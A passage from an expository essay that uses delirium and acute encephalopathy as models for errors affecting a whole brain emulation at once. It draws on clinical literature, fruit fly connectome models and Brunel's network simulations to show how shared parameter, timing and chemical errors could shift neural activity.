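# Delirium and global encephalopathy as models for systemic errors in brain emulations

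## What delirium, encephalopathy and brain emulation are

Delirium is an acute state of confusion in which a person's attention and awareness fail, usually within hours or days, and then come and go during the day. Infection, liver failure, a drug or withdrawal from a drug can cause it, typically by disturbing the whole brain at once. A brain emulation is software, built from a scan of a particular brain's structure, that reproduces that brain's internal causal workings. Nobody has yet achieved this for any mammal. An emulation could be wrong everywhere at once, for example if every simulated neuron were slightly too excitable or every signal slightly late. Delirium is the obvious place to look for how a human brain responds to that general kind of disturbance.

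Louise Gallie, a former intensive care patient, described her own delirium in the journal *Intensive Care Medicine* in 2023. An operation on her oesophagus had led to a large tear, severe sepsis and acute kidney injury, and she spent ten days on a ventilator. She has one pleasant memory of a party with balloons. She did not want to leave it, so she bit down when someone tried to take the strange pipe out of her mouth. But she sums up those weeks as "terror". She experienced real events as part of a false and frightening world. She felt nuns torturing her by carving a picture of Jesus into her forearm, and learned later that staff had been putting a line into an artery there. She also remembers an underground swimming pool, which she now traces to the smell of chlorine in a corridor on the way to a scanner.

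A faulty emulation might be in such a state. Patients like Gallie are a reason to doubt that a brain, or a copy of one, can go badly wrong only by failing cleanly, with no organised activity and so, presumably, no experience. No published work appears to develop the comparison at length. Most of what connects the large clinical literature on delirium to the small technical literature on emulation is inference.

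### Delirium and acute encephalopathy

Doctors diagnose delirium from the patient's history and an examination. Kieswick and Gibbison (2026), in *Critical care delirium*, note that no blood test or other investigation identifies it reliably. The usual standard is the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, currently in the edition known as DSM-5-TR. The Carlat Report's *DSM-5-TR Delirium Diagnostic Criteria* (2023) condenses its criteria into five conditions:

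- The patient has trouble focusing, holding and shifting attention, and is less aware of the surroundings.
- Some other part of cognition is disturbed as well, such as memory, orientation, language or perception.
- The symptoms develop within hours or a few days and typically fluctuate in severity during the day.
- Neither an underlying neurocognitive disorder (dementia, for example) nor a state of severely reduced arousal such as coma accounts for the disturbance.
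- The evidence points to a medical condition, or to intoxication or withdrawal, as the cause.

Under the fourth condition, only people who are awake enough to be confused can have delirium. The fifth requires a bodily cause, so an emulation with wrong settings could not strictly qualify, however confused it was. "Delirium-like state" is a more careful term for its condition, though the choice of term makes no substantive difference. Fear is not among the criteria, so a patient can meet all of them without being frightened, and the diagnosis alone doesn't establish how the state feels.

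Doctors have long used a second word, encephalopathy, for much the same patients. Slooter, Otte and colleagues (2020), in *Updated nomenclature of delirium and acute encephalopathy*, searched the literature and found that almost 99% of the citations were between papers with the same word in the title. Papers in neurology and general medicine journals tended to use "encephalopathy" in their titles, while those in psychiatry, geriatrics, anaesthesia and intensive care journals tended to use "delirium". Some of this separation may be an artefact, since the search also included papers on chronic encephalopathy, which is a different condition.

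The panel, whose recommendations ten medical societies endorsed, gave each term a separate meaning. Acute encephalopathy is the disease process in the brain, which develops in less than four weeks and usually within hours to a few days. Delirium and coma are clinical states that this process can produce. A third state, "subsyndromal delirium", covers acute changes that resemble delirium but do not meet the full criteria. Seizures or movement disorders may also occur. The panel advised doctors to stop using looser terms such as "acute confusional state" and "acute brain failure". A later consensus statement from the French intensive care society, *Management of severe acute encephalopathy in the ICU*, uses the same scheme. It adds that acute encephalopathy commonly accompanies a systemic disturbance (sepsis, a metabolic derangement, intoxication, withdrawal) and less often reflects an acute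 disease of the brain itself.

This distinction between process and state applies fairly well to emulations, though this is an inference. A systemic error, one that affects all or most of an emulation at once, would correspond to the encephalopathy, and the emulation's resulting behavior would correspond to the delirium or coma. In patients, the same sort of process can lead to either delirium or coma. Normal function and coma are separated by a confused range in which the brain is still awake but no longer coherent, and the width of that range matters a good deal.

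The psychiatrist Zbigniew Lipowski distinguished hyperactive and hypoactive forms of delirium in 1983 and added a mixed form in 1990, according to *Phenotypes and subphenotypes of delirium* (Bowman, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). Patients with hyperactive delirium talk louder and faster, move restlessly and may wander. They are more prone to fear, hallucinations and euphoria than hypoactive patients, who speak little and slowly, sleep a great deal and seem apathetic or withdrawn, though they too may have disturbed perceptions. The mixed form combines features of both, and a patient's subtype can change during a hospital stay. Symptoms also vary widely within a single day, and Kieswick and Gibbison warn that the most widely used bedside test captures only one moment, so even two tests a day may miss the condition.

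Quiet patients are easy to misread. *First Person Account COVID 19 Delirium in a Doctor* (Arumi, Bulbena-Cabre and Bulbena, 2021) presents the recollections of a physician who spent about two months on a ventilator and, by his own description, hardly responded to anything. He remembered an inner life more intense than any he had known, which included visiting airports and luxury hotels, being buried alive in an uncle's grave, and drowning in a pool. Someone watching him would have seen almost nothing of what he later recalled. The account is weak evidence about hypoactive delirium in particular, because his memories cannot establish when the experiences happened and sedation may account for much of his stillness.

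Kieswick and Gibbison estimate that delirium affects about a third of patients in general intensive care, based on a one-day survey of 497 patients in 104 units across 11 countries, which found 32.3%, and a systematic review of 27,342 patients, which found 31.8%. Among patients on ventilators the figure reaches 75%. Other estimates are higher (Bowman and colleagues give 45 to 87% for intensive care), and much of the variation comes from which patients a study includes and which test it uses. The hypoactive form is the most common. *Neurological Complications in Intensive Care Units* reports that 17% of all intensive care patients had hypoactive delirium, 10% had mixed delirium, and 4% had hyperactive delirium, which is probably the form most people picture, with an agitated patient pulling at tubes.

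### How a brain emulation would work

The standard account of brain emulation is still Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It distinguishes simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from emulation, which does so through the same internal causes.

They also state this formally. Let a brain have a state *x(t)* that changes from moment to moment under a rule *f*, given some input *I*, and let another rule *g* turn the state into output:

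*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

A computer model has its own state *X*, rule of change *F* and output rule *G*. The model is a simulation if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance when both start from similar states and receive the same inputs. A simulation is also an emulation if *F* is the same as the brain's rule *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No emulation of a real brain could meet the strict version, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until the model diverges from the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Since brains function despite that noise, such a model would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original brain might have behaved.

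That standard compares sizes, which may be the wrong comparison for systemic errors. Suppose each of 10,000 simulated neurons has a small, independent error. The errors mostly cancel when averaged over the group, leaving an average error about a hundredth the size of a typical individual one. If all 10,000 neurons have the same error in the same direction, nothing cancels, so an error too small to matter in any one neuron could matter a great deal in the population. This is an inference from elementary statistics, but it is the main reason to treat errors that run through a whole emulation separately from scattered ones.

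To build an emulation, researchers would first fix the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin sections and image them. The Oxford workshop settled on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then trace the neurons through the images, find the synapses, sort cells into types and estimate the parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. The results would go into a database, and a simulator would run the model forward in time. Because a brain receives signals from a body and sends signals back, the simulator would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Most of the workshop's participants expected that the model would have to represent at least the individual spikes of neurons, and possibly the chemistry inside the cells.

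A scan of dead tissue leaves many of the parameters undetermined. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that electron microscopy, the usual imaging method, reveals little about which transmitters, receptors and ion channels a cell has. They therefore propose first recording activity in the living brain, then using the recordings to fit the parameters and check the finished model. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any animal. Current models also largely omit neuromodulators, the chemicals such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline that change how large populations of neurons respond.

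Sandberg and Bostrom measure success on a ladder, which runs roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Parts list, scan, database | A complete inventory of the brain's components, matched to a detailed scan |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model produces a substantial range of basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or an awake state |
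| 4 | Species-generic emulation | It shows the full range of human behaviour and capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Its activity resembles that of one particular, fully functioning brain more than any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | It can fill a human role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | It has subjective experiences of the same kind the original brain would have had |
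| 6c | Personal identity emulation | It is a continuation of the original person |

A delirious emulation has no obvious place on this ladder. It might well reach level 3, since its activity would be recognisably that of an awake brain, but it would fall short of level 5. It would have experiences, but not the ones the healthy original would have had, so by the wording of level 6b it would not count as a mind emulation. Elsewhere Sandberg and Bostrom define a mind emulation more loosely, as one correct enough to produce "the phenomenological effects of a mind", and a delirious emulation might meet that definition. Because the ladder ranks successes, a project that used it as a checklist could record "level 6b not reached" for a system that was conscious and terrified.

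### The state of the field in late 2026

The best-known attempt so far simulates a fruit fly. In early March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the video. The team joined an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 highly simplified neurons, to an existing model of the fly's body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and pre-trained controllers turn those commands into leg movements. The brain and body models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

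The company's chief executive announced on social media that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself works towards brain emulation, rebutted the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Its main objection is that the body model already has walking and grooming built in, so even a random signal in place of the brain could produce something that looks like a fly. The foundation holds that testing an emulation requires comparing its internal activity with that of a living brain, and the demonstration included no such comparison.

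Eon Systems had conceded much of this in its own write-up. The company says it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, describes the displayed visual activity as "somewhat decorative", and lists learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger as largely missing. The remaining dispute is mostly about the word "upload", and the critics have the better case. On the 2008 ladder, the fly looks like a brain database with a simplified simulation attached, and nobody has shown that it reaches level 3.

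The foundation points out that a simulated fly body with built-in stabilisers smooths out chaotic or badly timed signals from the brain model, so the viewer sees a normal step. A human emulation might likewise look composed while the activity inside was badly disordered, if its simulated body or speech software corrected too much.

The maps are improving quickly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *A connectomics milestone* (2026). With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Within days, people online had connected models built on the map to video games and robots, and some viewers worried that somebody was torturing a virtual fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded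 a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

Emulations of mammalian brains are much further off. Januszewski and Jain describe work on a portion of the mouse brain and call the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons, and a simulation needs more than size to count as an emulation. No one has emulated a mammal's brain, so there is no faulty mammalian emulation to examine either.

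### The assumption about consciousness

An emulation could be frightened only if an accurate emulation of a conscious brain could itself be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly left consciousness out of their roadmap, but they wrote that level 6b requires multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical systems can have the same mental state. They wrote that the levels up to 6a need no strong metaphysical assumption.

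Many philosophers and scientists accept the thesis, at least in the form that the right computation is enough for a mind. Others reject it, some because they think consciousness depends on the biology of living tissue. Defenders of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it ran. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that sufficiently successful emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That seems too hopeful, because even a sceptic would expect an accurate emulation of a person to say it was conscious. The original would have said so, and the emulation reproduces the causes of the original's speech.

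To think a faulty emulation could be conscious, one must also assume that a copy can lose accuracy without losing consciousness. Delirium offers evidence for this, since patients like Gallie still have experiences even though their brain function is far from normal. It offers no evidence on whether software can have experiences at all. Anyone who thinks software cannot should conclude that no emulation would feel anything, whether deranged or perfect.

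## Errors that affect a whole emulation at once

At least four kinds of error could affect a whole emulation. Its processes could run at the wrong times relative to one another. A parameter shared by many neurons could have the wrong value. The chemistry around the neurons could be missing or badly calibrated. The emulation could also start from a state that no living brain is ever in. This grouping and the bodily parallels below are inferences. The fruit fly model behind Eon Systems' demonstration is a useful example because its equations fit in a few lines.

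### The equations of the fly model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain as "leaky integrate-and-fire" units. Such a unit adds up its incoming signals as a voltage, steadily loses that voltage, and fires a spike if it reaches a threshold. With *u* for the voltage above its resting level and *g* for the input, the equations are:

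*du/dt = (g − u) / T*, *dg/dt = −g / τ*

The constant *T* sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and *τ* sets how fast the input fades. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps after a short delay by *w*, which is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by the strength *W* of a single synapse. The jump is positive if the upstream neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory.

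| Quantity | Value | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Resting voltage | −52 mV | Every neuron |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV | Every neuron |
| Membrane time constant *T* | 20 ms | Every neuron |
| Pause after a spike | 2.2 ms | Every neuron |
| Fading time of input *τ* | 5 ms | Every synapse |
| Delay from spike to effect | 1.8 ms | Every connection |
| Strength of one synapse *W* | 0.275 mV | Every synapse |

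Only the wiring and the sign of each neuron's output vary across the brain. Most of the values in the table come from earlier fly models and recordings, but *W* was a free parameter. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that when sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, would fire at roughly 80% of its maximum rate. They therefore used a single feeding reflex to set the strength of every synapse in the brain.

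Solving the equations shows that one incoming spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most *w × r^(1/(1−r))*, where *r* is the ratio *τ/T*. Here *r* is a quarter, so the peak rise is about 0.16*w*. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a single spike from one neuron can make another fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect them. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which reuses these parameters, gives the same figure.

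### Timing

Running an emulation slowly does no harm by itself, because the program computes the same sequence of states however long each one takes. Shiu and colleagues' program needed about five minutes of processor time for each simulated second, which made it some 300 times slower than a fly, but this did not change the model's activity.

The same holds if someone slows the model's own processes, as long as everything slows together. Suppose that *T*, *τ*, the delay, the pause after each spike and the intervals between inputs all double. The equations then have the same solution stretched over twice the time, and every neuron fires the same spikes in the same order. The ratio *r* is still a quarter, so the requirement is still 160 synapses. Anyone who expects emulations to have experiences more or less has to assume that experience depends on what an emulation computes. If it does, the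 emulated person could not notice the slowdown, because they could judge time only by the emulation's own processes and its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly slow the simulated environment along with the emulation.

If *τ* alone doubles, the ratio rises to a half, the peak rises to 0.25*w*, and about 100 synapses are enough. An error in timing can therefore make every neuron in the brain more excitable without changing any synaptic strength.

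Mismatches of this kind could enter an emulation through conduction delays, among other points. In the fly model every connection has the same delay regardless of length, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) keeps that constant delay in a version for a specialised chip. This may matter little in a brain less than a millimetre across. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the fastest axons in a human brain carry a signal from one side to the other in about 1 millisecond. A thin fibre without insulation, conducting at around 1 metre per second, would take about 100 milliseconds. A project that used a poor formula for converting an axon's thickness into speed would get the delays wrong on long connections and nearly right on short ones.

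The update step, the interval at which the program recalculates everything, is another source of error. Sandberg and Bostrom think a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds would be needed to capture spike timing fully. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two neurons fired first, and differences under 5 milliseconds matter. If the step is too coarse, spikes that should arrive one after another arrive together. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) runs the fly model with a step of 0.1 milliseconds, well below that range.

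The link to the body has much coarser timing. The Eon fly's brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which is long enough for a signal to cross eight synapses in a row. Eon Systems concedes that this may be too slow for some behaviours. A person whose sensations lagged behind their movements by a fixed amount would have a similar problem.

Shiu and colleagues did not test how sensitive the model is to the delay, the pause after a spike, or *T*. They reasoned that changing these generally only raises or lowers firing rates, which they were already varying through the inputs. This is reasonable for predicting whether a motor neuron fires, but less reassuring for a human emulation, and they warn that their model may reproduce precise dynamics poorly.

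Hypothermia is probably the closest bodily equivalent to an error that affects a whole emulation at once. Cold slows nearly everything in the brain, but it slows different ion channels and pumps by different amounts, while events outside the body continue at their usual speed. People whose body temperature keeps falling become confused before they lose consciousness.

### Shared parameters

If *W* rises by 30%, the number of synapses that one neuron needs to fire another drops from about 160 to about 125 across the whole brain. If *W* falls by 30%, the number rises to about 230. Researchers already adjust *W* to suit their models. *From perception to valence*, a study of taste in flies, changes it to control how far activity spreads from taste neurons through the connectome. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) sets it to 1.5 mV, more than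 five times the original value, in a slightly different neuron model. Nobody measured either number in a fly, and each was chosen to make a particular model work on a particular task.

A shared setting can also go wrong when it is reused on new data. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* keeps *W* unchanged on a new wiring diagram. In that diagram, a Kenyon cell, a type of neuron in the fly's memory centre, has 36.6 outgoing synaptic links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier diagram, and the study does not correct for the difference. If the difference comes from how the two projects detected synapses, the model's Kenyon cells as a class have far too weak an output.

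A human emulation would presumably not use one strength for every synapse, but its cells would still share some parameters. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop, told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that without recordings of activity, turning brain images into parameters relies on libraries of correlations between structure and function. If a library has the wrong entry for one cell type, every emulated cell of that type will have the same error.

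Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating parameters from images the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan. For example, "silent" synapses lack the receptors they need to respond normally, but look like working synapses under an electron microscope. Fitting parameters to recordings is also difficult, because quite different combinations of ion channels can produce the same activity. The combinations that work are isolated from one another, so most mixtures of them fail. Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of undisturbed activity are often consistent with more than one set of parameters, so they want experiments that stimulate neurons and measure the response. Koene complained that the 2008 report dealt almost entirely with structure and neglected how to work out what each component does.

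Shiu and colleagues tested some shared errors, using 164 predictions that they could compare with experiments on flies. With the standard model, 91% of these predictions were correct.

| Change to the whole model | Predictions that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| *W* reduced by 30% | 85% |
| *W* increased by 30% | 88% |
| Inhibition weakened by 50% | 88% |
| Inhibition strengthened by 50% | 89% |

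These are small losses, but the test was lenient. When the researchers changed *W*, they also adjusted the sensory input to compensate, which partly undoes the error. Most of the predictions came from a screen that tested whether activating each of 106 cell types would move the proboscis, and for the great majority the correct prediction was that it would not. Without the screen, the standard model's accuracy was 84%. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) gives the same 91% as the "behavior accuracy" of the Eon fly, although Shiu and colleagues had measured it on a brain model without a body.

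Getting the sign of a neurotransmitter's effect wrong disrupted the model more. About 24% of the fly's neurons probably release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons, and the model treats all of them as inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made them all excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 16%.

Drugs that act on one type of receptor are a biological parallel to errors that affect a whole emulation. Benzodiazepines, for example, strengthen inhibition wherever the brain has the receptors they bind to, and sudden withdrawal from alcohol leaves inhibition too weak.

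### Chemistry

Current models differ most from a real brain in how they handle neuromodulators. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 known neuromodulators. They judged that modelling all the modulatory interactions was "probably crucial", because these affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. In their table of complications, they rated undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to be needed but only a minor problem to implement, because these would resemble the known ones. Elsewhere they called building quantitative models of modulatory interactions a sizeable challenge, which seems the better estimate. Models still largely leave neuromodulation out, and Zanichelli and colleagues add that recordings of it are sparse.

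The omission matters even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often did not follow the routes the wiring diagram predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses.

The fly model has no neuromodulation. About 7% of the fly's neurons probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine (roughly the insect counterpart of noradrenaline), but Shiu and colleagues treated them as ordinary excitatory neurons. One cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but hardly affects it in the model. They suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model lacks. When they disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells, the flies behaved as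 if the cells had been silenced, which supports this explanation.

Neurons in the model are also silent until something stimulates them. Inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing, so the model lacks the constant interplay of excitation and inhibition in a living brain. It also omits electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* that leaving them out means missing many parallel pathways. Eon Systems notes that real flies respond differently to the same stimulus when they are hungry, aroused or recently mated, which a model with almost no internal states cannot reproduce.

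The effect of leaving neuromodulators out of an emulation depends on where its neuron parameters came from. If researchers fitted the parameters to recordings from an alert animal, the parameters would already include the neuromodulators' average effect. The emulation would lack only the variation in that effect, and might be stuck at one level of alertness. If the parameters came from isolated tissue with no neuromodulators in it, the emulation would lack their effect altogether. Mixing the two sources could be worse than using either alone, because some regions would be set for waking and others would not.

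A simulated body can also cause chemical errors. Sandberg and Bostrom note that it might have to supply the brain with signals such as glucose levels, hormones and salinity. They expect this to be manageable, with some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds that mostly change no faster than once a second. But if the glucose level were left at a default of zero, an emulation with working glucose sensors would receive the signals of a severe hypoglycaemic attack, even though it doesn't need glucose to run.

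Chemical errors have the closest bodily parallels, since low sodium, low blood sugar, liver failure and drugs that block acetylcholine can all cause delirium.

Learning also depends on chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom come closest to the subject of delirium when they write that an emulation whose synapses could not change would probably be a "severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new memories. This amnesia differs from delirium, though. People who have it after damage to the hippocampus can often pay attention and hold a sensible conversation, and they lose track mainly because they cannot retain what has just happened.

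### The missing starting state

A scan of fixed tissue records structure, but it may lose the calcium concentrations inside cells, the degree to which each synapse has used up its vesicles (the packets of transmitter it releases), and the neuromodulators diffusing between cells. It also loses the ongoing activity that holds working memory. The emulation's builders have to choose starting values for all of these, and a convenient choice could be wrong everywhere in the same direction. If every synapse started with a full supply of vesicles, many would transmit more strongly in the first moments than they do in a brain that has been active all day.

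Sandberg and Bostrom expected that losing the brain's state during scanning would cause some amnesia for the time just before the scan, but rated it very unlikely that an emulation would need that state. Their evidence is that people recover from coma, and that some people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have regained their abilities and personality. Koene agreed that the state was probably unnecessary, but thought that researchers might well have to record activity in living tissue anyway to learn how the components behave.

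The recoveries are good evidence that a brain can restart, but weaker evidence about an emulation, because those patients restarted with their own chemistry and with living cells that could restore normal concentrations. The recoveries also show only the patients' final state. People are often confused for a time as they wake from a coma or a general anaesthetic, and this confusion is the closest bodily parallel to this error.

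How long an emulation stayed confused would depend on its slowest processes. The fly model starts each run with no activity, and since its longest time constant is 20 milliseconds, almost no trace of the starting state remains after a tenth of a second. A human emulation might include synaptic changes that last for minutes and changes in gene expression that take hours. If the rest of the model were correct, the error should fade, unless the brain can settle into another stable pattern of activity.

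### Shared errors, independent errors and noise

A simple formula shows how large a group of neurons has to be before shared errors outweigh scattered ones. Suppose that each neuron's excitability is off by a shared error *b* plus an independent random error of typical size *s*. For the average over *N* neurons, the typical error is:

*√(b² + s²/N)*

If the shared error *b* is 1% and the random error *s* is 10%, the shared error is ten times smaller than the random one in any single neuron. Averaged over 10,000 neurons, the random error shrinks to 0.1% while the shared error stays at 1%, which makes the shared error ten times larger. The two are equal at 100 neurons, a tiny fraction of a human brain.

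In the fly model, a scattered error did more damage than shared ones, but the scattered error was very large and the brain was small. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them in the intact model. Shared changes of 30% or 50% had less drastic effects. Shuffling, however, can give a connection of 100 synapses the weight of a connection with only one. In a small brain, errors also have fewer neurons over which to cancel out. The fly's circuit for cleaning its antennae, for example, runs through a neuron called aBN1, and there is just one on each side of the brain. Neurons that researchers can identify individually appear to be a minority in larger brains.

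*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) separates the two effects better. It compares the real wiring of a fly larva with 1,000 scrambled versions in which every neuron keeps its number of connections and its total outgoing weight. Those totals largely determine the overall size of the network's response, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go. A shared error in synaptic strength changes the totals, so it should alter the overall level of activity, which scattered errors mostly would not.

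This is a problem for Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly fluctuate by millivolts as neurons fire, and Sandberg and Bostrom use these fluctuations as a guide to how precise the simulated variables need to be. If every neuron in the fly model rested half a millivolt too close to its threshold, the error would be well within such fluctuations, yet it would permanently cut the number of synapses needed to fire a neuron from about 160 to about 150 throughout the model. Unlike noise, which pushes a neuron up at one moment and down at the next, a fixed offset always pushes it the same way. A safer criterion would average both the error and the noise over large groups of neurons and long stretches of time before comparing them.

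Nobody knows how much shared error a human emulation could tolerate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations and has not settled which biological details an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building one model at the highest possible resolution and then degrading it until the differences became noticeable. To test systemic errors, the experiment would have to shift a parameter in every neuron in the same way, because changing a few neurons at a time, or all of them at random, could make the model look far more robust than it is.

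## What neural circuits do when every part is shifted together

In simulations and isolated nervous tissue, neural circuits whose parts are all shifted at once tend to work normally up to a point, then stay active in a different or broken pattern. Some fall silent, mostly after a large shift or the loss of an input they depend on. The evidence comes from random networks of model neurons, a simulated piece of rat cortex and the nerve cells that drive a crab's stomach. It concerns only patterns of activity, and there is little reason to think these circuits have experiences. It can therefore show whether a disturbed emulation is likely to have any organised activity left, but not whether it would be frightened.

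### Weakening every inhibitory synapse

Brunel (2000), in *Dynamics of Sparsely Connected Networks of Excitatory and Inhibitory Spiking Neurons*, worked out how a randomly wired network behaves as its settings change. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units like those in the fly model. The simulated version has 10,000 excitatory and 2,500 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron receives signals from 1,000 excitatory and 250 inhibitory neurons in the network, and from 1,000 excitatory neurons outside it. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 20 mV above rest. An excitatory spike raises the receiving neuron's voltage by 0.1 mV after a delay of 1.5 milliseconds. An inhibitory spike lowers it by *g* times as much, so *g* is the relative strength of inhibition.

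Because excitatory inputs outnumber inhibitory ones by four to one, a neuron's average input is proportional to:

*E + R(1 − g/4)*

Here *E* is the firing rate of the outside neurons and *R* is the firing rate of the network. If *g* is above 4, inhibition dominates, so extra firing in the network reduces the input to its neurons and brings activity back down. If *g* is below 4, extra firing increases that input.

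Outside input alone brings the average input to the threshold when *E* is 20 / (0.1 × 1,000 × 0.02), or 10 spikes a second, where 0.02 is the membrane time constant in seconds. Brunel measures *E* in multiples of this rate. The simulations covered four combinations of *g* and *E*.

| *g* | Outside input (× threshold rate) | Single neurons | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Regular, at high rates | Almost fully synchronised |
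| 5 | 2 | Irregular, about 38 spikes a second | No strong common rhythm |
| 6 | 4 | Irregular, about 61 spikes a second | Fast rhythm, 180 cycles a second |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | Irregular, about 5.5 spikes a second | Slower rhythm, 22 cycles a second |

Neurons can also fire regularly without synchrony if excitation dominates and the delays vary between connections. Brunel compares the irregular state without a common rhythm to ordinary activity in the cortex.

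Suppose an emulated network should have *g* = 5, but an error makes every inhibitory synapse 25% too weak. Then *g* is 3.75, and 1 − *g*/4 rises from −0.25 to about +0.06, so excitation dominates. The table below shows the firing rates that follow from Brunel's equation for steady activity, with outside input at twice the threshold rate. All the values except the 38 are new calculations. The last column is for a network in which each neuron has 4,000 excitatory inputs from within the network, at 0.2 mV each.

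| Change to every inhibitory synapse | *g* | Spikes a second, 1,000 inputs | Spikes a second, 4,000 stronger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% stronger | 6.25 | 21 | 4 |
| None | 5 | 38 | 10 |
| 10% weaker | 4.5 | 57 | 19 |
| 20% weaker | 4 | 105 | 160 |
| 25% weaker | 3.75 | 160 | 400 |
| 40% weaker | 3 | 320 | 475 |

In the smaller network, the 25% error roughly quadruples the firing rate. In the larger one, it raises the rate about fortyfold, with most of the rise between 10% and 25%. Brunel notes that the change becomes more abrupt as the number of connections grows, which is a concern because neurons in the human cortex typically have thousands. The steady-state rates are only a rough guide once the neurons synchronise. In the smaller network, they start to synchronise slightly below *g* = 4, so the 25% error puts it near the boundary. The clearly synchronised simulation, at *g* = 3,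 corresponds to a 40% error.

Both networks keep firing when inhibition weakens. But hundreds of spikes a second, nearly in synchrony, looks more like a seizure than like confusion, and real neurons could not sustain it for long. The smaller errors are probably more relevant to delirium. With inhibition 10% too weak, the smaller network still fires irregularly and only 50% faster than it should.

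An error that weakens or strengthens all synapses equally leaves *g* unchanged but moves the threshold rate. If every synapse is 30% too weak, the threshold rate rises from 10 to about 14 spikes a second, so outside neurons firing at 12 would no longer be enough. The network could then fail for lack of input even though the balance between excitation and inhibition is correct.

Halving the strength of inhibition did little harm to the fly model, but that model has no ongoing activity for inhibition to restrain. A human emulation would have ongoing activity everywhere, so Brunel's network is the better guide to how weaker inhibition would affect it.

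### Late signals and weak input

If all the delays in Brunel's network are too long, the network can develop a rhythm it should not have. Extra firing causes extra inhibition one delay later, which reduces the firing. After another delay the inhibition falls too, and the firing recovers. When inhibition and outside input are both strong, this cycle sustains itself, with a period of roughly four delays. Its frequency is about 167 cycles a second with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, 125 with 2 milliseconds and 83 with 3. Longer delays also make the cycle easier to start, because the inhibitory feedback it needs is inversely proportional to the square root of the delay. Doubling the delay reduces the feedback needed by about 30%.

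Differences between delays help to prevent synchrony. Brunel compared a network in which every delay was 1.5 milliseconds with one in which the delays were spread evenly between 0 and 3 milliseconds. The average delay was the same, but the second network stayed free of a common rhythm over a much wider range of settings. A human emulation that used the same delay for every connection, as the fly model does, might therefore synchronise too easily even if the average delay was correct.

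When outside input is near the threshold rate, a chance dip in activity can push the whole network into near silence, and the time it needs to recover depends on the membrane time constant. The network then alternates between activity and near silence at 22 cycles a second. This is slower than the rhythm of 180 cycles a second, but still several times faster than the slow waves in the EEGs of delirious patients. With still less input, the network stays quiet. An emulation might fail this way if its builders left out much of the input that a brain receives from the body or from its own arousal systems.

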